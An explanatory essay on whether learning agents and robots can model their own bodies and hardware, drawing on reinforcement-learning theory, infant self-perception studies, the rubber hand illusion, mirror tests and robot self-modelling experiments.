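# Self-modelling in learning agents: can an AI form a model of its own hardware?

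## What would count as a model of one's own hardware?

In self-modelling, a learning system builds a representation of itself and uses it to make predictions. Roboticists study it because a machine that can learn its own shape doesn't need an engineer to measure it, and can detect when a part has bent or broken. Chip designers use a simpler version to keep processors within their heat and power limits. Self-modelling poses a problem for the theory of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, because in the standard equations the learner is outside the world it learns about, so its own computer can't be part of that world.

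People in these fields use "self-model" for quite different things. A robot that can predict how far it can reach has one, and so does a phone whose software forecasts its processor's power draw. Having such a model doesn't settle whether either system also represents the fact that its decisions come from a physical object that someone could unplug.

### Agents, percepts and hypotheses

An agent is a system that chooses actions and receives observations, and often rewards, in return. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a thesis on idealised learning agents, uses the standard formulation. At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and then receives a percept $e_t = (o_t, r_t)$, made up of an observation $o_t$ (such as a camera image) and a reward $r_t$, a number that scores how well things are going. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far,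 $a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 \dots a_t e_t$. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action given the history, and an environment is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next percept given the history and the latest action.

The agent does not know which environment it faces. A Bayesian agent deals with this by starting from a collection of possible environments, its hypothesis class, giving each some probability, and moving probability towards those that predicted what in fact happened. Take a robot whose forearm is either 30 or 40 cm long, with each length at one half. The robot swings the forearm towards a button 38 cm from the elbow. If the forearm is 40 cm long, the button clicks nine times in ten; if it is 30 cm long, the button clicks only through a fault, one time in ten. The button clicks. The probability of 40 cm is now

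$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9,$$

and a second click takes it to about 0.99.

But suppose the forearm is really 35 cm long. The button will hardly ever click, and the robot will become nearly certain of 30 cm. It will stay wrong for good, because it gave 35 cm no probability at the start. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates a theorem that a Bayesian learner's predictions converge rapidly to the truth if its class of models contains a good one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that any analysis that assumes the true environment is in the class no longer applies when it isn't. "My choices come from that computer" is a hypothesis about hardware, and a Bayesian agent can come to believe it only if something in its class amounts to it.

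The usual set-up treats the policy and the environment as two separate functions, which makes it awkward to describe an agent modelling its own hardware. *AIXIjs* (2017), which presents a software demonstration of such agents, calls the model implicitly dualistic and adds that a real agent will be inside its environment. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) illustrate the difference with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, which he interacts with only through a screen and buttons. He can hold every possible game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because nothing in the game can affect his brain. Emmy lives inside the world she acts on. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store an accurate and detailed model of it, and she is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her. Every physical machine is in Emmy's position,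 though many use learning rules designed for an agent in Alexei's.

### The arm

In one example, a robot arm sits on a table, with a camera above it and a computer in a box underneath. The computer runs the learning program that picks the arm's movements. The motors have their own power supply.

A self-model is any representation that an agent uses to predict facts about itself. The most familiar kind is a body model, which covers the agent's physical shape and how it moves. To use a body model, the agent needs to know its present posture. People know theirs through proprioception, the sense of where their limbs are without looking. Robots have a simpler equivalent, the values of their joint angles, which *Body models in humans, animals, and robots* (Hoffmann, 2020) calls "proprioception", in quotation marks.

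Kinematics is the geometry that turns those angles into positions. For an arm that moves in a plane, with an upper part of length $L_1$, a forearm of length $L_2$, a shoulder angle $\theta_1$ and an elbow angle $\theta_2$, the hand is at

$$x = L_1\cos\theta_1 + L_2\cos(\theta_1+\theta_2), \qquad y = L_1\sin\theta_1 + L_2\sin(\theta_1+\theta_2).$$

If the lengths are 40 and 30 cm, the shoulder is at 0° and the elbow is at 90°, the hand is 40 cm out and 30 cm up. Real robots use a longer version of the same calculation. Hoffmann describes the iCub, a humanoid robot whose engineers describe each link of the body with four numbers and multiply the resulting transformations together from torso to hand. The reverse calculation, from a desired hand position to the joint angles, is harder, and it has many solutions for an arm with more than six joints. Engineers can get the iCub's numbers from its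 design, but the arm on the table has to learn its two lengths from experience. It moves about, records its joint angles and the hand's position in the camera image, and keeps the lengths that fit best.

Kinematics gives the hand's position for a known posture, whereas a forward model predicts the sensory result of an action. *Towards a neuro-computational account of prism adaptation* explains that, in theories of human movement, a forward model uses an estimate of the body's current state, a copy of the motor command and some representation of the causal relationship between the two. If the arm's elbow is at 90° and about to turn 10° further, its forward model should predict that the camera will show the hand about 34.8 cm out and 29.5 cm up.

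The test for a body model is to have it predict where the hand will be in postures not used in learning, and then to measure where the hand actually is. Chen and Tan (2026) warn in *Analytic Robot Self-Model* that a model can fit the camera images well without having the kinematics right. They checked their model against the position of a real arm's hand and found a median error of 6.4 mm.

An accurate self-model need not be complete. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021) point out that models of forward kinematics capture only limited aspects of a body, such as where the hand ends up. They propose predicting which points in space the whole body fills, though this still captures only geometry. In *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) used a space-filling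 model to help a humanoid copy human postures, but they had to support the robot from outside because the model left out physics.

A self-model, in the sense used here, is a device for prediction, and it need not be conscious either. One can test its predictions without settling whether any conscious experience accompanies them. Hod Lipson, whose laboratory at Columbia University built the space-filling model of 2021, describes self-modelling as a primitive form of self-awareness, but in Columbia Engineering's *A Robot Learns to Imagine Itself* (2022) he calls his robot's self-awareness "trivial compared to that of humans".

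A robot arm's model of its lengths, its angles and the space it occupies leaves out the computer that controls it. The model would be the same if the computer stood in the next building and sent its commands by cable. An arm could therefore pass every test of reaching without having any representation of the computer.

### The box under the table

Now add a thermometer and a power meter to the box, and feed their readings into the agent's percepts. There are regularities here to learn, as there were in the arm. The box draws more power when the program plans hard, and it warms up. A simple model of the temperature $T$ from one minute to the next, for a power draw of $P$ watts, would be

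$$T_{t+1} = T_t + aP_t - b\,(T_t - T_{\text{room}}).$$

Suppose an agent's computer warms by 0.05 °C a minute for each watt it draws, and each minute loses a tenth of its excess over the room's temperature of 20 °C. When the agent is idle, the computer draws 20 watts and settles at 30 °C. When the agent then plans hard, the computer draws 60 watts, reaches 32 °C in the first minute and levels off at 50 °C. An agent that has worked out these constants from its own readings has a hardware model, which is a self-model of the computer that runs it.

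Such models are ordinary. *A 20-Year Retrospective on Power and Thermal Modeling and Management* (2025) reviews systems that predict a processor's future temperature or power and adjust its settings in advance. *Intelligent Management of Mobile Systems through Computational Self-Awareness* (Donyanavard, Rahmani and colleagues, 2020) borrows a term from psychology, using "computational self-awareness" to mean a computing system's ability to recognise its own state, its possible actions, and the effects of those actions on itself, its goals and its surroundings. The self-model used for this is most often a linear regression, so there is little reason to read much into the name.

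Their chapter also shows that a poor hardware model makes control slower and less accurate. A chip's dynamic power rises with its clock frequency and with the square of its voltage. The fast cores on their test chip run at 0.90 volts up to 800 MHz and at 1.25 volts from 1,600 MHz, so doubling the frequency from 800 to 1,600 MHz multiplies dynamic power by nearly four, which a linear model does not fit. A controller built on a single linear model of the full range tracked its power target with a mean squared error of 0.013, against 0.003 for a controller confined to a range where a linear model fits, and it took more than twice as long to settle after a change of target. A mobile chip of this kind has no limbs to model, so a hardware model does not require a body model. Having a body model does not imply having a hardware model either.

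The natural test is to have the agent predict readings from the computer under loads it has not met before. This shows whether the agent has a good model of a computer, but not whether that computer is its own. In *ZeroDVFS* (Pivezhandi, Banisharif and colleagues, 2026), a learning program predicted the temperature and performance of a small Nvidia board from the choice of clock frequency and processor cores, with an average error of 10.9%. The program learned on a separate server, so it had a serviceable model of the board but none of the machine it was running on. The model was also specific to that board, since the error rose to 64.5% and 73.2% when the researchers applied it unchanged to two other boards.

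A better test would use two identical computers, each with a thermometer, and run the agent on only one. The experimenter would give the agent problems of varying difficulty. If the agent has a model of its own hardware, it should predict that a long period of planning will warm the computer it runs on but not the other.

### What unplugging the box would do

Dependence on hardware means that the agent's future choices are produced by that computer, and change or stop if somebody alters it. An agent can pass the two-box test without representing this fact. If asked what happens when the computer is unplugged, it may correctly predict that the power meter will drop to zero and the temperature will drift down to 20 °C. But its model may not link the state of the computer to its own next action, because in the standard set-up actions come from the policy, which is not part of the environment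 that the agent models.

The omission can make a bad plan look good. Suppose the arm earns one point for each part it sorts, sorts one part a minute, and loses 0.2 points a minute for the electricity the box uses. A hundred minutes of ordinary work therefore earns 100 points minus 20 for power, or 80. The agent also considers pulling the plug and then sorting for a hundred minutes. If its model includes the saving on electricity but not the agent's need for power to act, the plan's predicted score is 100. Its actual score would be zero, because the agent cannot act once it is unplugged. Better thermometers would not fix this error, because it comes from what the model leaves out and not from inaccurate readings.

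The argument appeared earlier in discussions of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's uncomputable ideal agent, where critics worry that such an agent would drop an anvil on its own computer. *The Problem with AIXI*, a mock dialogue between a critic and a defender, considers a remedy like the thermometer but far more thorough: a scanner reads the states of the agent's transistors and feeds them to the agent as input. The critic answers that the agent could learn to predict the scanner perfectly without learning that its future behaviour depends on the object being scanned. The critic seems right that an agent can predict a reading without representing what it means for its own later choices. There is still dispute over whether some other kind of experience could teach such an agent better.

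Philosophers have described a similar gap. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), Perry recalls following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had correctly believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and straightened the sack in his own cart only when he came to believe that *he* was making one. Similarly, the arm might learn from a video that the arm on bench four goes still whenever the box beneath it loses power. If it is the arm on bench four, this is a true belief about its own hardware, but the belief won't help it until it also has something equivalent to "and that box is doing my choosing". Not everyone accepts that such beliefs form a special category. *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical* quotes Cappelen and Dever,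 who in 2013 called the entire topic an illusion, though it judges Perry's later reply to them devastating. The example is useful whichever side is right, because it requires only that the shopper's behaviour changed when he made the connection.

The connection doesn't require much knowledge of the hardware, either. People knew that a blow to the head could end a person's thinking long before they knew what a neuron was. If the arm's designers programmed in just the fact that no further actions follow once that plug is out, the arm would reject the plan to unplug itself, even with no information about watts or degrees.

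Testing whether an agent represents its dependence on its computer requires threatening that computer and seeing whether the agent acts sensibly. In one test, a part rolls behind the two boxes under the table, and the arm can reach it only by pulling out one of their power cords. An arm that represents its dependence will pull the idle box's cord, while an arm with only a hardware model has no reason to prefer either. In another test, experimenters announce a power cut at noon and watch whether the arm sorts the most valuable parts first. The evidence is whether the agent's plans take the loss of later actions into account. The agent doesn't have to resist being switched off, and if a shutdown best serves its goal, the sensible thing is to let it happen.

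An agent can pass the test because of its training, without representing that its choices depend on its hardware. In the system of Pivezhandi and colleagues, part of the reward is a score for each processor core: −1 if the core is hotter than 50 °C, and otherwise the number of degrees it is below that limit. The score depends only on temperature, so a program trained on it will keep the processor cool whether or not it represents what overheating might do to its own choices. The threat in the test therefore has to be one that training neither rewarded nor punished. An agent that does represent its dependence may still pull the wrong cord if it expects no reward from anything it could do afterwards.

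## How do people and animals learn which body is theirs?

The designers of the arm on the table can tell its program which arm in the camera image to watch. A newborn baby sees its own legs, its parents' hands and the bars of a cot, and has to learn without such help which of these belong to its body. A long-standing idea in developmental psychology is that it learns this by matching movements. When a baby kicks, it feels the kick and sees a leg move at the same moment, in the same direction and with the same vigour, and little else in the room moves like that. A contingency is a reliable match, in time and form, between what an agent does or feels and what it sees.

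### Matching a felt movement to a sight

An agent that uses this cue starts with a signal from inside. The signal may be the command it sent to its muscles or motors, or the feeling of the movement that followed. From that signal the agent predicts what the movement should look like, which is the job of a forward model. It then compares the prediction with each moving thing in view. If $\hat v_t$ is the predicted movement at time $t$, and $v_{i,t}$ is the movement of candidate $i$, the average error over $n$ moments is

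$$E_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(v_{i,t}-\hat v_t\right)^2,$$

and the candidate with the smallest error is the best guess at the agent's own body.

Suppose a baby watches two screens, each showing a pair of legs, and an observer scores every second as 1 for a kick and 0 for stillness. Over six seconds, the baby's own movements are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0. A live picture of its legs gives the same sequence, so the error is zero. Another baby's legs give 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, which doesn't match in four of the six seconds, for an error of 0.67. The comparison needs some tolerance for delay. If the live picture reaches the screen a second late, the sequence becomes 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, which also has an error of 0.67, so a strict comparison would reject the baby's own legs. Direction matters as well as timing, because in a picture with left and right swapped, every kick comes at the right moment but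 goes the wrong way.

A baby can make this comparison without knowing what its legs look like, or even that it has legs. But it has to move, and the other things in view must not move in step with it.

### Babies watching their own legs

Infants in early experiments could distinguish a live picture of themselves from a recording, but it was unclear how. The pictures showed their faces, and a live picture keeps constant eye contact with the baby, while a recording does not. The infants could also see their own hands, so they might have been comparing the sight of their hands with the picture. Bahrick and Watson (1985) removed these cues one at a time in *Detection of Intermodal Proprioceptive-Visual Contingency as a Potential Basis of Self-Perception*.

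They began by filming infants only from the waist down. Twenty 5-month-olds, all wearing yellow booties, sat facing two televisions for four minutes. One showed the infant's own legs live, and the other replayed the previous infant's live picture, so across the group the two screens showed about the same amount of kicking. The infants spent 65% of their looking time on the other baby, and 16 of the 20 looked at the other baby more than at themselves. If infants had no preference, 16 or more out of 20 would favour the other baby only about six times in a thousand.

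These infants could still look down and see their legs. For the next twenty, the researchers stretched a large bib from the infant's neck to a tray, which hid the legs completely. The result hardly changed, with 66% of looking time going to the other baby and 17 of the 20 infants preferring that screen. The infants might still have recognised their own clothes or the shape of their legs, so a third group of twenty, also wearing the bib, saw themselves on both screens, live on one and recorded a few minutes earlier on the other. They spent 69% of their looking time on the recording, and 18 of the 20 preferred it, which the legs' appearance could not explain.

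The third group had already watched four minutes of live video while the researchers made the recording, and may have grown bored with the live picture. But as Bahrick and Watson point out, infants bored only with the live picture must still be able to tell it from the recording.

Bahrick and Watson suggest that infants preferred legs that were not theirs because the live picture of their own legs was dull, repeating what they could already feel. They expected younger infants, who might still be learning about contingency, to prefer their own legs. Instead, 29 three-month-olds spent an average of 47% of their time looking at the other baby. Only three of them were near an even split, while 14 looked mostly at themselves and 12 mostly at the other baby. The infants may have been at different stages of a shift in interest from themselves to other people, or some may have favoured one side of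 the room.

Rochat and Morgan (1995) provided better evidence about 3-month-olds in *Spatial Determinants in the Perception of Self-Produced Leg Movements*. They showed 60 infants, some aged 3 months and others 4 to 5 months, two live views of their own legs, so the timing in both views matched the infants' movements. Across three experiments, they varied the legs' orientation on the screen, their direction of movement, or both. Both age groups looked longer at the view with left and right swapped, and they kicked more while watching it. So even the younger infants were comparing the direction of the movement they felt with the direction they saw.

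Infants' looking preferences also depend on what they are doing. *2 Functional Orientations of Self-Exploration in Infancy* (1998) describes a follow-up with twenty infants, who again looked longer at the swapped view when there was nothing to kick. When the picture included an object that made a sound if they kicked it, they tended to look longer at the unswapped view. This makes sense, since a picture that moves the right way is more useful to a baby aiming at a target. Because preferences change with the task, an infant who shows no preference between two pictures may still be able to tell them apart.

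Infants can match sight with touch before they have much control over their limbs. According to *Body Perception in Newborns*, babies in their first days can distinguish touches they see and feel together from touches they see and feel five seconds apart. The same article describes an earlier experiment in which 7- and 10-month-olds noticed whether strokes on a doll's legs, shown on a screen, matched the touches they felt. The 10-month-olds' preference between matching and mismatched strokes disappeared when wooden blocks replaced the doll's legs. By that age, timing seems to matter more to infants when the object on the screen looks like a body.

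None of this shows that the infants took the matching legs to be their own. Bahrick and Watson say that one cannot tell from their results whether an infant perceives itself or merely responds to a match. Bednarski, Musholt and Grosse Wiesmann (2022) argue in *Do infants have agency?* that an agent must be able to control something, and that noticing that a picture moves along with one's leg is a different ability from using the leg to control the picture.

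The preference is also less reliable than the early results suggested. In *Infants' preference for delayed visual feedback revisited*, Zmyj showed 6-month-olds live and delayed pictures of their legs. One group showed no preference for the delayed picture. A second group, tested twice, preferred it both times, but an individual infant's preference in one session did not predict its preference in the other. A review, *Detection of sensorimotor contingencies in infants before the age of 1 year* (2020), suggests that babies may be sensitive to some contingencies and not to others.

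If children come to know themselves through contingency, infants who are good at detecting it might recognise themselves sooner. Klein-Radukic and Zmyj (2020) tested this with 113 children in *No evidence for infants’ contingency detection as a precursor of toddlers’ self-recognition*. How the children responded to contingency at 6 and 9 months did not predict whether they recognised themselves in a mirror at 18 months or on video at 26 months. They take this to support the view that self-recognition develops independently of experience with contingencies, which seems too strong. If a baby's preference changes from one session to the next, one or two sessions are a poor measure of that baby and would predict little even if contingency were important. There is good evidence that 5-month-olds as a group can detect contingency, but much weaker evidence that this leads a child to recognise itself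 a year later.

### When the wrong hand matches

Experimenters can create a false match between what adults see and what they feel. In the rubber hand illusion, a person rests one hand behind a screen and looks at a rubber hand on the table. An experimenter strokes both hands with paintbrushes, in time with each other. After a while, many people seem to feel the touch on the rubber hand and say that it feels like their own.

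In the original experiment, published in 1998, eight of the ten participants used words of ownership about the rubber hand before anyone asked about it. A second experiment measured where people felt their real hand was. With their eyes closed, they slid their right index finger along a straight edge under the table until it seemed level with the left one. After synchronised stroking, their reaches shifted by an average of 23 mm towards the rubber hand. When the strokes were slightly out of step, the shift was 13 mm in the opposite direction. The synchronised group reported the illusion 42% of the time, compared with 7% for the other group.

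The illusion has limits similar to those in the infant experiments. *Synchronous motor imagery and visual feedback of finger movement* reports that 10 to 12 seconds of stroking is usually enough to start it, that delays of more than 300 milliseconds break it, and that the rubber hand has to lie at an angle similar to the real one's. In *Neural Substrates of Body Ownership and Agency during Voluntary Movement*, which used a moving rubber hand, timing accounted for about 22% of the variation in how strongly people felt that the hand was theirs, the hand's orientation for about 9%, and whether they made the movement voluntarily for only about 1%.

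This last figure bears on whether the comparison uses the command to move or the feeling of movement. A voluntary movement involves both, while a movement imposed by somebody else produces only the feeling. Bahrick and Watson could not separate the two because their infants kicked freely. In *Moving a Rubber Hand that Feels Like Your Own*, Kalckert and Ehrsson (2012) devised a way to separate them, using a version of the illusion in which a mechanical link makes the rubber hand tap in time with the participant's hidden hand. According to *Cortical Regions Encoding Hardness Perception Modulated by Visual Information*, when an experimenter moved both hands together, the participants felt that the rubber hand was theirs but not that they were moving it.

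Kalckert's thesis, *Moving a rubber hand*, concludes that the sense of owning a limb and the sense of moving it are separate processes. People feel that a limb is theirs when the signals from the moving limb agree in space and time. They feel that they are moving it when what happens matches what they intended. A robot could make either comparison, since it has joint sensors and a record of its commands, and the results could differ. If someone pushes the robot's arm, the joint readings will still match the camera image, but the commands won't.

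Researchers seriously disagree about whether the rubber hand illusion is an illusion of the senses. The usual explanation is that the brain combines sight, touch and proprioception, and identifies the rubber hand as the best fit. But participants can often guess what an experimenter hopes to hear, and some people also seem able to change what they experience to meet a goal. *Reversing the rubber hand illusion with demand characteristics and phenomenological control* proposes this trait as an alternative explanation. In support, the University of Sussex's *New paper points the finger at the Rubber Hand Illusion* cites a study of 353 people by Lush and colleagues. People who responded strongly to imaginative suggestion also tended to respond strongly to the rubber hand, and the university's article concludes that the illusion is partly or entirely an effect of suggestion.

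Ehrsson, Fotopoulou and colleagues (2022) rejected that reading in *No specific relationship between hypnotic suggestibility and the rubber hand illusion*. Suggestibility might not affect the illusion specifically, because suggestible people might give high ratings to almost any question about odd experiences, even when the strokes are mistimed. That would not explain why well-timed strokes have a stronger effect than mistimed ones. The critics answer that participants can guess that well-timed strokes are meant to have a stronger effect. Measurements other than questionnaires might help, and NeuroBanter's *What's up with the rubber hand illusion?* (2020) mentions several that researchers have used, including shifts in felt hand position and changes in skin temperature. However, a person who expects their hand to feel closer to the rubber one might well reach in the wrong place.

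If suggestion fully explains the illusion, the illusion is not evidence that a matching process in the brain can go wrong. Matching would still have this weakness, because an agent that accepts whatever best fits its movements will accept a false hand if that hand fits better than anything else it can see.

### Mirrors and marks

Comparative psychologists test whether an animal recognises its reflection with the mark test, which they took from Gordon Gallup's work with chimpanzees in 1970. An experimenter puts a mark on the animal's face, where the animal can see it only in a mirror, and watches whether the animal then touches the mark on its own face. A mirror offers nearly perfect contingency, but detecting that contingency is not enough to pass. The animal also has to use the reflection to find a place on its body that it cannot see directly.

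At around 2 years old, children begin to behave in front of a mirror as if they recognise themselves. They can tell live video of their legs from a recording more than a year earlier, so recognising a reflection must take more than detecting that an image moves as they do. Children seem to find it harder still to recognise themselves in delayed videos and photographs, which don't move in step with them. *Investigating self-recognition in bonobos* reports that children start to respond to such images by exploring unseen parts of their bodies at 18 to 24 months, but that self-recognition from these images is fully established only between 24 and 48 months. Children aged 24 to 36 months had more trouble than children a year older working out from a delayed video that they had a sticker on their heads.

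The same article describes an experiment with five young chimpanzees, three of which recognised themselves in mirrors. Those three were better than the other two at removing stickers from their heads while watching themselves on video, whether the video was live or delayed by one to four seconds. A delay that long would prevent the rubber hand illusion. The tasks are different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the chimpanzees did not depend on exact synchrony. They may have learned to allow for the delay, or may already have known what they looked like.

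Researchers have long argued about what the mark test measures. *Self-awareness in human and chimpanzee infants* traces how psychologists who study children and those who study animals came to run it differently. When the procedures and the standard for passing were comparable, chimpanzee infants did about as well as human ones. Help from the child's mother seemed to improve performance, perhaps because it prompted well-rehearsed answers such as the child's name. A pass may therefore partly reflect practice. An animal can also fail because it sees the mark but doesn't care about it, rather than because it lacks self-knowledge.

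One way round this is to measure where animals look, which doesn't require them to respond to a mark. In the bonobo study, time with a mirror reduced how long the animals looked at themselves but not how long they looked at unfamiliar bonobos. This suggests that they may have come to recognise themselves, but they may also have just tired of a familiar face without connecting it to their own bodies.

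### Knowing a body without knowing a brain

A baby learns about its legs by comparing the movement it feels with the movement it sees. This comparison happens in the brain, but it does not teach the baby about its brain. Proprioception does not extend to the baby's neurons, and the baby can master its body without knowing that they exist.

Adults, too, cannot observe how their brains decide which hand is theirs. Participants in rubber hand experiments can report that the hand feels like theirs, but not whether the feeling comes from combining their senses or responding to suggestion. Psychologists disagree about which explanation is right, and because they can't settle it by asking participants, they rely on indirect evidence, such as millimetres of drift in where participants feel their real hand to be and correlations across hundreds of people.

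Damage to the brain can be just as hard to notice from inside. After a stroke, some people who can no longer move an arm insist that they can, a condition called anosognosia. One proposed explanation is that the patient still predicts the movement but no longer registers that it failed to happen. If so, the stroke has impaired the patient's ability to compare predicted and actual movement, so they cannot use that comparison to discover the fault. A doctor can see that the arm isn't moving and examine a scan of the damage, but the patient has no such view of their brain from inside.

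People learned what brains do mostly by studying other people. Aristotle knew which body was his, but he thought that the heart, not the brain, was the seat of sensation. The evidence against him came from head wounds, strokes and dissections, which let physicians connect damage to specific parts of the brain with the loss of specific abilities. Applying this knowledge to oneself takes a further step, much like Perry's realisation in the supermarket that he was the shopper spilling sugar. People do have some first-hand evidence, since drinking alcohol changes how they think, but this doesn't by itself show which organ is responsible.

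### Three predictions for machines

A machine with joint sensors and a camera should be able to find its own body by contingency alone, without a label, a blueprint or a picture of itself. It should succeed even beside an identical machine, as Chen and colleagues report for their humanoid. The infant experiments suggest that it would do badly when it keeps still, when the camera picture arrives late and the program doesn't allow for the delay, or when left and right are reversed. Finding its body this way would not show that the machine can recognise itself in a photograph, which gives it no movement to match.

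Synchronised false cues should mislead the program. Suppose the arm on the table has a 30 cm forearm, and an experimenter hides it and shows the camera a second arm instead, which has a 35 cm forearm and copies every movement of the first. The joint readings will match the picture, so the program should adopt the second arm as its own and learn the wrong length. Its real hand will then stop 5 cm short when it reaches for something with the forearm extended. Moving in unusual ways won't expose the trick, because the copy will move in the same ways. The program would need other evidence, such as a touch sensor that registers no contact when the second arm presses a button. This prediction doesn't depend on the argument about suggestion, since the program isn't trying to please an experimenter.

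Learning about its body should not teach the machine about the computer that runs it. The arm can learn its lengths to the millimetre from joint angles and camera images that contain no information about the computer. One likely exception is that if the processor overheats and slows down, the arm's movements may start to lag behind its commands, and a program that tracks this lag would have some evidence about its hardware. But the program couldn't tell from the lag alone whether the cause was a hot processor, a worn motor or a bad cable. To find out, it would need readings from the computer itself, or a chance to see what happens to other machines when somebody damages their computers. People needed the same sort of evidence to learn about brains.

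## Can a robot learn the shape of its body by watching itself move?

Most robots get their body models from engineers. Scientists in California built the robot Shakey around the time of the moon landings with a model of itself already loaded, and *A self-aware robot taught itself how to use its body* (Rao, 2022) reports that preloading a model has since become fairly common. A preloaded model suits a machine that repeats one job, but it works less well for a robot that changes tools, bends a link in a collision or is built slightly differently from its drawings. A few laboratories have therefore had robots learn the model from their own movements.

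The robots in these studies mostly have an easier task than a baby watching two pairs of legs. Only one body is in view, or the researchers have told the program which pixels belong to the robot, so the program doesn't have to work out which body is its own. It has to learn only the body's shape and how it moves. In 2026, Chen, Gao and colleagues gave their humanoid the harder task of identifying its own body.

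The usual procedure begins with motor babbling, in which the robot makes many varied movements, generally at random and with no task in view. For each movement $i$, it records the command or joint reading $u_i$ and the resulting sensor reading $y_i$, such as a camera image. A program then fits a predictor $f$, with adjustable numbers $w$, by making the total squared error

$$\sum_i \left(y_i - f(u_i; w)\right)^2$$

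as small as it can. To plan, the robot tries out movements in the predictor instead of on its motors. If it has to touch a ball, the program searches for joint angles that put the predicted hand on the ball, and only then moves the arm.

### Working out two lengths

Take a two-link arm, smaller than the one on the table. Its program knows that an elbow joins an upper arm to a forearm, but not how long either part is. A camera reads only the hand's horizontal reach, $x$. With the shoulder at 0°, the kinematic formula reduces to

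$$x = L_1 + L_2\cos\theta_2.$$

With the elbow straight, the camera measures a reach of 50 cm, so the upper arm and forearm add up to 50 cm. With the elbow at 90°, the forearm points straight up and adds nothing to the reach. The camera now measures 30 cm, so the upper arm is 30 cm long and the forearm is 20 cm. Two different poses are enough to work out the forearm's length, even though the camera never measured it directly. Repeating the straight pose a thousand times would give a more precise total but wouldn't show how long each part is.

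Now something hits the arm, and its straight reach drops to 42 cm. The program can calculate that the arm is 8 cm shorter, but not which segment shortened. The upper arm could now be 22 cm with the forearm unchanged, or the forearm could be 12 cm with the upper arm unchanged. Repeating the bent pose shows which is true, because the camera will measure 22 cm if the upper arm is shorter and 30 cm if the forearm is.

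Some poses separate the two explanations better than others. Their predictions differ by

$$(30 + 12\cos\theta_2) - (22 + 20\cos\theta_2) = 8\,(1-\cos\theta_2).$$

The difference is zero when the arm is straight, about 0.1 cm with the elbow at 10°, 8 cm at 90°, and 16 cm if the forearm can fold back fully against the upper arm. If the camera's readings can be off by a few centimetres, a slight bend won't show which injury the robot has, and the full fold is the best test. A robot that picks its poses at random will waste some of them on slight bends. It would do better to keep every body model that still fits the readings and choose the movement for which those models' predictions differ most.

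### A robot that chose its own experiments

Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006), in *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling*, built a four-legged robot that learned the shape of its body by moving and measuring the results. It had eight motorised joints and no camera. Two sensors measured how its main body tilted, and its program fitted models of the body to those readings. Sensors in the joints only confirmed that each limb had reached the commanded angle. The researchers gave the program a physics simulator and limited its models to flat arrangements of eight limbs, but they didn't specify how the limbs connected, so a model could have them forming one long chain or branching out from a centre.

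The robot began with an arbitrary movement. The program then searched for 15 body models that tilted in the simulator as the real robot had. Next, it looked for the movement for which the models' predicted tilts differed most. The robot made that movement, and the program used the new readings in another round of fitting. After 16 rounds, the program used its most accurate model to design a way of walking.

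The researchers ran this procedure 30 times and compared it with two cruder ones, allowing each method 16 movements and roughly 250,000 simulations per run. In one, the robot made 16 random movements and the program fitted its models afterwards. In the other, the program alternated between moving and fitting, but chose movements at random. Choosing movements by disagreement led to the right body plan in 13 of the 30 runs, compared with 7 and 8 for the random methods. With so few runs, chance could account for that gap. The average error of the final models is better evidence, because individual runs varied by only about 1.5 cm around the averages, which were 7.3 cm with chosen movements and 9.6 and 9.7 cm with random ones. Alternating between random movements and fitting did no better than fitting at the end, so the benefit came from how the movements were chosen.

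Even the best method got the body plan wrong in 17 runs, and the robot had no way to look at itself and see which ones. But the program could check how closely its competing models agreed, and agreement was loosely correlated with accuracy (a rank correlation of about 0.43). The researchers took the run whose models agreed most and had the program design 30 gaits using that run's best model. The distances the real robot covered with these gaits didn't quite match the predictions, probably because the simulator handled friction poorly. But the robot consistently moved forward, which it did not do with 30 random gaits.

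The researchers then removed the lower part of one leg. Starting from the model of the intact robot, the program made another 16 movements and estimated the damaged leg's new length. The true length was 9.7 cm, and the average error over 30 runs was 2.2 cm, compared with 5.6 and 4.6 cm for random movements. Although the error was more than a fifth of the true length, the revised model was good enough for the program to design a different gait, and the robot kept moving forward.

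Keeping the number of trial movements low matters in practice. Bongard told Scientific American that earlier robots might have needed hundreds of thousands of them to recover from damage, and that a planetary rover might damage itself further or fall off a cliff while trying.

The program had some help, because after the damage it kept the arrangement of limbs in its model fixed and could change only their sizes. It could therefore model a shortened leg, but not a jammed motor or a detached limb hanging by its cable.

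### From the hand to the whole body

Columbia Engineering's *Robots Learn How to Move By Watching Themselves* compares the models of 2006 to stick figures. Lipson's group later trained models that needed no explicit list of limbs. In *Task-agnostic self-modeling machines* (2019), Kwiatkowski and Lipson trained one that predicted the position of the end of the robot's arm. "Task-agnostic" means that the robot did not gather its data for any particular task, so one model could serve many tasks.

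Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origins of Self-Modeling*, examined when a self-model is worth training. Using data from robots of varying complexity, they either trained a reinforcement learner directly or first trained a self-model for the learner to practise on. The self-model's advantage grew with the number of independent movements a robot could make, which accounted for about 90% of the variation in that advantage. This is plausible because each added joint multiplies the postures a robot might have to try on its real body. If each joint can take ten positions, an arm with two joints has 100 postures and could try them all, whereas a robot with twelve joints has a trillion.

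A robot whose self-model predicts only the position of its hand can move the hand past a vase but hit the vase with its elbow. The model that Chen and colleagues posted in 2021 and published in *Science Robotics* in 2022 avoids this by representing the space that the whole body fills. In a US National Science Foundation statement, *Engineers build a self-aware, self-training robot that can avoid obstacles*, Chen compares the model to people's sense of how much space they fill when their eyes are closed.

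The model is a neural network that takes a point in space and a set of joint angles, and outputs zero if the point would lie on the robot's surface in that posture. One part of the network processes the point, another processes the angles, and a third combines the two. A program can draw the body in any posture, including ones the robot has never been in, by testing many points.

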